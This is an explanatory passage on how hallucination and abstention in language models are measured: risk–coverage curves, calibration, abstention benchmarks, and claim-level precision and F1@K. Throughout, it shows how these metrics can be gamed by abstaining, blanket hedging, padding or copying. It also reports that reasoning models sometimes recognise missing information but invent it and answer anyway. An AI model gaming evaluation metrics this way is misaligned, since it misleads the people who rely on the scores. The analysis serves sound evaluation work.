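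They propose dividing the wrong answers by all questions, as in the last column of the table, and averaging those values instead. A mistake in first place then adds ten percentage points to the average, one in second place adds nine, and so on down to one. They call this average the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). For the ten answers, it is 11%.

The two areas can rank models in opposite orders. The comparison below also includes AUROC, a common measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

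| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the wrong answers, out of ten | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 11% | 18% |

Model A knows more and ranks its answers slightly better, yet it has the worse AURC because of one confident mistake.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal when comparing two real image classifiers. The more accurate one, which also ranked its answers better, had the worse AURC because of a few confident errors out of 446. The images it got wrong in those cases were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can also magnify labelling mistakes. Across six image datasets and 13 confidence measures, switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

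With many questions, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

This is the chance that, if we draw two answers at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. Improving either accuracy or AUROC always lowers it.

Traub and colleagues acknowledge that selective risk is still the right measure for someone who has already chosen a cut-off. A person who reads only a model's most confident answers has good reason to care if the top-ranked one is wrong. At a single cut-off, Traub and colleagues' generalised risk is the error rate, which a model can reduce to zero by answering nothing. The area under the generalised risk curve avoids this because it covers every cut-off, including the one at which the model answers everything.

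### Knowing, ranking and choosing a cut-off

A model's published error rate can fall for three different reasons. If the model learns more facts, its error falls even at full coverage. If it gets better at ranking its answers, its error stays the same at full coverage but falls at lower coverage. If its developer only raises the confidence cut-off for answering, the model moves to a different point on the same curve of error against coverage.

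Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, write that many claims of reduced hallucination amount to this last change. They ask developers to show that a new method gives more correct answers at the same error rate.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests the effect of a cut-off for answering. Eleven models listed the information needed for each question, rated how well they could support each item, and answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, coverage fell from 100% to 87.6%. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 78.7%.

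The models thus lost about two correct answers for every wrong one they avoided. Declining questions at random would have lost nearly seven correct answers for each wrong one avoided, so the ratings did help identify wrong answers. Still, declining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

### Calibration does not guarantee ranking

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. (This differs from the calibration gap of base models, which concerns the probabilities of whole texts.) A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, just as a weather forecaster can be calibrated while giving the same chance of rain every day.

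Suppose the fitted model must answer all 100 questions in the birthday quiz, and it gets the 80 known birthdays right and all 20 guesses wrong. It could state its confidence in several ways.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | yes | 0.5 | 20% |
| 100% for known birthdays, 0.3% for guesses | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 60% for known birthdays, 10% for guesses | no | 1 | 0 |

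If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer, a confidence cut-off can only release all its answers or none. A model that reports 60% for every correct answer and 10% for every wrong one gives inaccurate numbers, but a cut-off between them separates its answers perfectly. A tester could correct those numbers by checking the model on questions with known answers, then replacing 60% with 100% and 10% with 0%. This wouldn't help the model that always reports 80%, because its confidence contains no information about individual answers.

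*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) points out that researchers use "calibration" both for how well confidence matches the frequency of correct answers and for how well it ranks answers. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, combines the two. In the table it is 0.16 for the model that always reports 80%, about 0 for the well-separated and calibrated model, and 0.13 for the one that reports 60% and 10%.

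*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to evaluate 15 models on 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103, although it was underconfident, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

How well real models rank their answers depends on the subject. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a comparison of 33 models on multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.78 on factual questions but only 0.54 on formal ones, which is close to chance. It also depends on when the model states its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models rated their confidence before and after solving each problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79 in mathematics, but the gains for factual recall were modest. That makes sense because working through a calculation can expose a mistake, while recalling a fact such as a birthday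 involves few steps.

Some models barely vary their stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 out of 100 for almost all its answers. One group of 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of ratings. When the researchers buried the evidence in longer material, models from six companies stated a confidence for 167 wrong answers, and 72% of those ratings were about 80 or higher.

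### Questions that nobody could answer

Every question so far has had an answer that some model might know, but other tests include questions that have no answer because a detail is missing or the premise is false. In one example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), someone says a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of a drug for their dog and asks how much to give, which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight.

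AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones on which a model should abstain. The questions that call for abstention fall into six categories: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Some are mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. A language model judges whether each response is an abstention, which can be a request for clarification as well as "I don't know". Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

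The test uses two measures:

- abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains;
- abstention precision, the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.

A model that always abstains has 100% recall on any set of questions. Its precision equals the share of questions that are unanswerable, which the test's designers determine. Researchers often combine precision and recall using their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

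| Unanswerable questions | Abstainer's recall | Abstainer's precision | Abstainer's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 44.7% | 100% | 44.7% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |

The middle row shows the mix in a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench questions that Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used to test their training method in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, had an average F1 of 0.59, and their model reached 0.68 at its most cautious setting. Always abstaining would have scored about 0.62 on the whole sample. The comparison is rough because the models' figures are averages over the 20 datasets, but it shows that an F1 of 0.6 means little without the score for always abstaining.

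Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because they found that the models' precision was generally high. That is reasonable for models that seldom abstain without cause, but a developer who trained a model to raise its recall could end up with one that abstains even when it should answer.

The tests covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models abstained hardly better than small ones. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, with little loss of precision.

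The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants from which developers had built them, and found that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. It was worse even on mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but didn't improve its abstention, and on one dataset made it worse. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, the models often invented one and then solved the problem.

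These models are old by now, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt even warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found internal signs that reasoning models recognise unsolvable problems that they still answer.

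The fault therefore lies at least partly in the decision to answer rather than in the ability to notice a problem, which should make it easier to fix. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with a reward for stopping once they had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models still answered answerable questions about as well as before.

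### A combined reliability score

The sorting into answerable and unanswerable questions ignores questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, therefore sort questions by what a particular model can do. Before training it to abstain, they test the model and call the questions it gets right "known" and the others "unknown". After training, they calculate two F1 scores:

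- For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct answers to known questions, and recall is the share of known questions it answers correctly.
- For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions it declines.

Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of these two. In the birthday quiz, 80 questions are known and 20 unknown. The cautious model in the table answers 60 known questions correctly, gets 5 unknown ones wrong and declines the rest.

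| | F1 for answering | F1 for abstaining | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fitted model, always answering | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious model | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The combined reliability score can separate methods that have similar F1 scores for abstaining. One method that An and Xu tested cut a Llama model's accuracy on science questions from 65.3% to 9.2%, while their own method kept it at 52.4%. The F1 scores for abstaining were close, at 0.50 and 0.53, but the reliability scores were 0.31 and 0.62.

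However, the abstainer and a model that answers everything and is right 80% of the time both score zero, although most people would prefer the second. The score also measures a model only against its own earlier knowledge. A model that has learned five facts, gives those and declines everything else gets a perfect 1, so evaluators have to report accuracy alongside the score.

### The case for graded uncertainty

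Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mainly by storing more facts, not by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They suspect models may never be able to perfectly separate their correct answers from their errors. If so, a developer can eliminate errors only by making the model withhold many correct answers.

A simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, shows how many correct answers a model may have to withhold to reduce its errors. The confidence scores are almost perfectly calibrated, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlap, with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring wrong answers down to 5% of all questions, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. It then answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declines the other 59%, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong. With the same distributions,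 reducing the error rate among the answers it gives to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the correct ones.

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They calculate that even at 0.85, the model would have to give up about 28% of its correct answers to meet the 5% target. The loss drops below 5% only when AUROC is at least 0.95.

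On a cleaned version of SimpleQA, models either answered nearly everything and made many errors, or made few errors and declined many questions. None came close to the ideal of many correct answers and few errors. Claude Fable 5.2 comes closer on a different test, AA-Omniscience, with 79% right and 12% wrong. But we can't tell from those two figures whether it is better at judging which of its answers are likely to be right or simply knows more.

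The loss is much smaller in some tasks. Arora and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer more or less cautiously depending on an instruction in the prompt. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Because the model could solve only about a fifth of the problems, that drop was roughly 15% of its correct answers, but it avoided almost 90% of its errors. A model can detect mistakes in a calculation, which may explain why this worked so much better than the simulation of factual recall would suggest. Even so, about a third of the answers it gave under the most cautious instruction were wrong.

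For the facts that remain uncertain, Yona and colleagues suggest that a model can give an answer and state its confidence, rather than only answer outright or abstain. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence. If a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, declining to give any of them withholds about 60 correct ones, whereas wording such as "I think it's 3 May, but I'm not certain" passes them on with a warning. A model that can search also needs this ability, because it has to decide when its memory is good enough and how far to trust what it finds.

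Constant hedging may annoy some people or strike them as incompetence, but Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark only the doubtful date or line of code. Training a model to do this is harder, because a fixed set of examples that teaches it to say "I'm not sure" will include facts it already knows, so it may learn to express unwarranted doubt.

### Hedging everything

If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model can get a hallucination rate of zero by adding "I might be wrong" to every answer, just as the abstainer gets an error rate of zero. Yona and colleagues recognise this and require hedges to be faithful, meaning that they match the model's actual uncertainty about each answer.

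They measure that uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly. If four of ten repeated answers contradict "3 May", the model's confidence in that date is 0.6. A second model then estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only from its wording. The faithfulness of a response is

1 − the average difference between the confidence its wording conveys and the model's actual confidence.

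If the wording conveys 0.6, the response scores 1. If the model states the date flatly, conveying 1.0, the response scores 0.6.

A model that is nearly always sure could do well on this measure by always sounding sure, so the final score averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and that 0.5 corresponds to wording unrelated to confidence. A model that always sounds certain would indeed score 0.5, but one that worded every answer to convey 50% confidence would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than the leading models, even though its wording would also be unrelated to its confidence.

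Ranking measures are harder to game. A tester can convert each hedge into a confidence score and use the scores to draw a risk–coverage curve. If the fitted model hedges all 100 birthdays equally, its AUROC is 0.5 and its error is about 20% at every level of coverage. If it hedges only its 20 guesses, its AUROC is 1 and its error stays at zero up to 80% coverage. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) avoids the conversion by having the model write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each sentence.

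A risk–coverage curve also depends on whether the answers are correct, which faithfulness does not. A model that gives the same wrong birthday ten times out of ten and states it without hedging is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call this an honest mistake, which only better knowledge can correct. It appears on the risk–coverage curve as an error at high confidence.

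## Long answers and summaries

A model either answers a short question or withholds the answer, but a biography contains dozens of claims, and a model can withhold some of them without saying "I don't know". It can write less, or write vaguely, for instance that Ada was born in spring rather than on 3 May. When summarising a document, it can also avoid errors by copying sentences from it. These milder forms of abstaining and copying are harder to notice because the result looks like a normal answer.

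### Checking one claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used way to score long answers. They asked models for biographies and checked them against Wikipedia:

1. Ask the model for a person's biography, and set aside any reply that declines to give one.
2. Break the biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
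3. Check whether Wikipedia supports each fact.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total, and average this share over all the biographies.

The sentence "Ada was born on 3 May and studied law in Leeds" contains three facts: her birthday, her subject and the city. If only the city is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3. Scoring whole sentences would be much cruder, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

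The score measures factual precision. If an answer has S supported claims and N others,

precision = S/(S + N).

In the first test, on 183 people, human checkers gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and Perplexity AI 9%, which presumably raised their scores.

Suppose one model writes three safe claims about Ada, all true, and another writes forty claims, of which 36 are true. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 90%, although the second gives twelve times as many true claims. An extra claim raises precision, on average, only if it is more likely to be right than the claims already in the answer. A model that opens with three certain facts therefore can't raise its precision by continuing, and may lower it. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often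 than those near the start, so stopping early also improved precision in practice.

They acknowledge that the score doesn't penalise a model for abstaining or writing little, and they recommend reporting the response rate and the number of facts alongside it. Their released code also includes a penalty that the paper's definition lacks. According to its instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* (2023) reproduces, the code lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts (about two sentences). The penalty would lower the score of the three-claim answer, but a model could avoid it by stating ten safe facts. Biographies written by people contained 29 facts on average.

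The table shows four of the models that Min and colleagues scored automatically on another 500 people. The last two columns are approximate because they are products of the published averages.

| | Responded | Facts per response | Precision | Supported facts per person asked | Other facts per person asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 61 | 73% | 39 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 37 | 72% | 22 | 9 |
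| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17 | 56% | 10 | 8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 77% | 51 | 47% | 18 | 21 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same precision, but GPT-4 supplied far more supported facts. Alpaca had higher precision than Vicuna but supplied about half as many supported facts. Vicuna is the better choice only if the harm from an unsupported fact is less than about two thirds of the benefit from a supported one.

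### Giving credit for detail

Measuring how much an answer leaves out is hard because nobody can list every fact that a good biography should contain. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed instead choosing K, the number of supported claims a reader wants. They also introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and SAFE, an automatic checker that looks up each claim with Google.

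*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines recall up to that number:

recall@K = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall@K, or 0 if the answer has no supported claims. For the two answers about Ada, with the abstainer added:

| | True claims | False claims | Precision | F1@3 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
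| Short answer | 3 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Long answer | 36 | 4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The short answer wins at K = 3, since both answers contain enough true claims and only the long one contains errors. The long answer wins when K is 4 or more. K represents how much detail the reader wants. It might be 1 for someone who asks only for a birthday and 64 for someone preparing an obituary.

The choice of K can also reverse the ranking of real models. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0. These figures imply that Haiku's answers contained roughly 40 supported claims each, and GPT-4 Turbo's close to 64 or more. At K = 178, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 dropped to 66.4.

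In some tasks K has a natural value. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives models a list of claims to include in a text, so K is the length of the list. *VERISCORE* (2024) instead sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested in each subject area, so a model's score depends on the other models in the test. If a tester replaced some of them with models whose answers contain more claims, K would rise and the score of an unchanged answer could fall.

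F1@K also encourages some guessing. As long as S is no larger than K, the harmonic mean simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(S + N + K).

While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if its probability of being true is greater than half the current F1@K. At K = 64, the long answer about Ada scores 0.69, so any claim with more than a 35% chance of being true is worth adding. Adding 28 claims, half of them false, would raise the score to 0.76. Once an answer has K supported claims, a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average.

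Like accuracy on short questions, F1@K gives no credit for declining. The abstainer gets 0, and so does an answer with forty false claims.

### Abstention in a test of long answers

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does give credit for declining to answer. The test picks random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. A program first classifies each reply as an abstention, a hallucination, or "aligned", meaning that it broadly matches a description of the subject. The program then checks the three details in the aligned replies.

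Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned replies 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its replies and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and Gemma on only 2.5%.

A model earns one point for each correct detail, up to three per question, and one point for an abstention. Its accuracy score is the share of all possible points it earns, adjusted for question difficulty. In the table, the share of requested details each model got right is calculated from the published rates, and the abstainer's score leaves out the difficulty adjustment.

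| | Abstained | Hallucinated, out of all replies | Hallucinated, out of attempts | Requested details right | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 100% | 0 | undefined | 0 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 60% | 19% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 44% | 18% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% | 22% | 49% | 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 8% | 33% | 50 |

Llama and Gemma supplied nearly the same share of correct details, so Llama's higher score comes entirely from its abstentions. That seems fair, since Gemma gave false details where Llama abstained. The two OpenAI models are harder to rank. GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions and hallucinated far less than GPT-4.1 mini, but it supplied a third fewer correct details. GPT-5 mini has a slightly higher accuracy score, but a reader who wanted the details and could check them might prefer GPT-4.1 mini.

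The abstainer's score of 33 is higher than those of six of the 25 models, including one with 72 billion parameters. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that abstains should at least tell people where to find the information.

### Long conversations with citations

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test models in conversations instead of on single answers. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, an automatic judge checks whether each source the tested model cites exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

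With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, and the rate for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search mostly solved the problem of invented sources. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the sources still didn't support 29.5% of its claims.

Fan and colleagues recognise that a model can improve its precision by making fewer claims, so they judge a random sample of five claims from each answer. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but short answers still have an advantage. Five random claims from the forty about Ada would still be 90% true on average, compared with 100% for the three safe claims.

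The number of claims matters when interpreting their results on reasoning effort. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell only slightly, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high effort. But the judge found 1,184 claims to check at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, so the number of supported claims in the sample rose from about 640 to about 800. The number of different references the model cited also rose, from 734 to 1,073. Fan and colleagues note that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities for hallucination. Longer answers also give the reader more correct material, which the rate doesn't measure.

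The length of the conversation also affects the rate. In the three subjects that require citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. Two models' rates are therefore comparable only after the same number of turns.

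In a separate experiment with short questions, models declined to answer much more often than in the long conversations. They tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but to guess about real, obscure ones. A model that declines a direct question may therefore still guess about the same subject in a long answer.

### Summaries that copy their source

Testers usually judge a summary by its faithfulness, meaning that the source document supports everything in it, whether or not the source is true. A sentence copied word for word passes automatically, so a program that always returned the first sentence of an article would get a nearly perfect score. *FEQA* (2020) describes summarisers that copy sentences as largely faithful for this reason, and reports that errors become more frequent as models reword more.

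Copying isn't completely safe. Suppose an article reads "Ada was born on 3 May. Carla is her cousin. She lives in Leeds." A summary made of the first and last sentences would wrongly imply that Ada lives in Leeds. The copied text also has to be relevant. Perplexity AI often copied search results into its biographies whether or not they were about the person, and Min and colleagues counted about 15% of its facts as irrelevant.

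Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked in *Faithful or Extractive?* whether methods reported to make summaries more faithful had merely made models copy more. They measured copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that appear in the source. One of their two datasets was Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline.

They sorted the training examples into four groups by the coverage of the human-written headline, then trained a separate BART model on each group. The training did not target faithfulness, so the four models show how much faithfulness copying alone can achieve. Three people judged each model's output for 200 articles.

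| Training group | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four points form a curve, and we can compare any other system with the curve at that system's level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call the difference between the system and the curve effective faithfulness. The next table uses straight lines between the points to estimate the rest of the curve.

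| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Curve at same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation removes training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and DAE trains only on words that a checker marks as factual. Both look three or four points better than ordinary BART, but neither beats a model that copies as much. With 200 articles, differences of about a point could be chance, so the experiment found no improvement beyond copying. On the other dataset, of how-to instructions, only DAE beat a model that copies as much.

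Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, generates a summary with each of the four models. A checker trained on human judgments then picks the one that copies least among those it classifies as faithful. The chosen summaries copy much less than ordinary BART's and are slightly more faithful. A better checker could improve the results much further, because when the choice was based on human judgments instead, 98% of the summaries were faithful at a coverage of 64%.

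Comparing systems at equal coverage requires training data with both heavily and lightly copied summaries. Coverage is also a rough measure, since it ignores word order. The summary "Ben taught Ada" has 100% coverage even if the source reads "Ada taught Ben", which makes the summary false. Readers also sometimes want copying. Ladhak and colleagues point out that someone who cared only about faithfulness could build a system that copies more.

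### What a summary leaderboard shows

Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, runs a well-known public ranking of models by how faithfully they summarise. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

Vectara publishes the answer rate and the average summary length in words alongside the hallucination rate. It includes the answer rate, which is the share of articles that the model summarised, because the hallucination rate leaves out refusals. The prompt allows a model to refuse if it can't summarise a text, and limits summaries to 20% of the original's length.

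In Vectara's launch results for this version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Several stronger models had higher rates, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all above 10%. The ranking of the top 25 included only models with an answer rate of at least 95%.

That cut-off limits but does not eliminate what a model can gain by refusing. Suppose a model hallucinates on half of the 100 hardest articles in a set of 1,000 and on 5% of the others. If it summarises everything, its hallucination rate is 9.5%. If it refuses 50 of the hard ones, its answer rate is exactly 95% and its hallucination rate drops to 7.4%.

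Length matters because a single unsupported claim makes the whole summary fail. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims fails 5% of the time and one with twenty fails 18% of the time. A model can therefore rank higher by writing shorter summaries, even if its error rate per claim stays the same. The prompt sets only a maximum length, but readers can check for this by comparing the models' average summary lengths.

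Neither figure measures copying. A program that returned the opening sentences of every article, up to the 20% limit, would have an answer rate of 100%, summaries of ordinary length and a hallucination rate close to zero. Readers would need a measure of copying, such as coverage, to detect this. They would also need to know whether the summaries included the main points.

### Trivial claims and repetition

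Metrics that count claims give every claim the same weight, however little the reader learns from it. For one of the 20 people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, a model can write "She was not born on 1 January", "She was not born on 2 January" and so on for forty dates. At most one of these claims is false, so the answer's precision and F1@40 are both at least 97.5%. Vague claims also score well, since one like "She was born before December" is right 92% of the time by chance.

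Real answers rarely go that far, but a model can pad a biography with the fact that a politician was involved in politics. *Beyond Precision* (2026) deals with this by building a list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measuring how much of the list the answer covers, weighted by importance. Suppose the list has four facts with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. An answer with only the last two covers half of the facts but 20% of the weight. The forty negative claims about a birthday would cover none of it. The result depends on the retrieved documents, so an answer gets no coverage credit for a true and useful fact that is missing from them.

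An answer can contain only true facts and still omit the important one. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

Repetition can also inflate the count, because a program that extracts claims sentence by sentence may count a fact and its paraphrase as two claims. A model could then approach any K by rewording what it has already written. Testers can prevent this by merging claims with the same meaning, but that requires another automatic judgment.

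### Mistakes by automatic checkers

Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography, so most testers use programs instead. Their own best programs came within 2 percentage points of the human scores for each of the three original models, but partly because wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones cancelled out. The two programs they recommend disagree considerably on newer models. One gave GPT-4 a precision of 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%, while the other gave them 59.9% and 60.4%, reversing their order.

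SAFE has a different weakness, which Fan and colleagues describe: it checks claims against only the short extracts that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim if the evidence is deep inside a document. They compared checkers with two human annotators on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with the humans on whether the source supported the claim 81.8% of the time, while Fan and colleagues' own judge, which uses full documents, agreed 87.9% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. In KGHaluBench, the program that sorts replies agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, and the one that checks details agreed 88% of the time.

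A checker's mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a checker misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The three safe claims about Ada would then score 90% precision on average, and the forty-claim answer 82%. All the apparent errors in the short answer would be the checker's mistakes. Similarly, if Vectara's detector wrongly flagged 3.3% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would tie with the leader.

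Automatic checkers may also favour copying. Ladhak and colleagues found that three automatic measures of faithfulness gave higher scores to models that copied more. Human judges also rated these models higher, so much of the difference is probably real, but a program that has trouble recognising paraphrases would exaggerate it. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limits of current detectors and propose one that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations.
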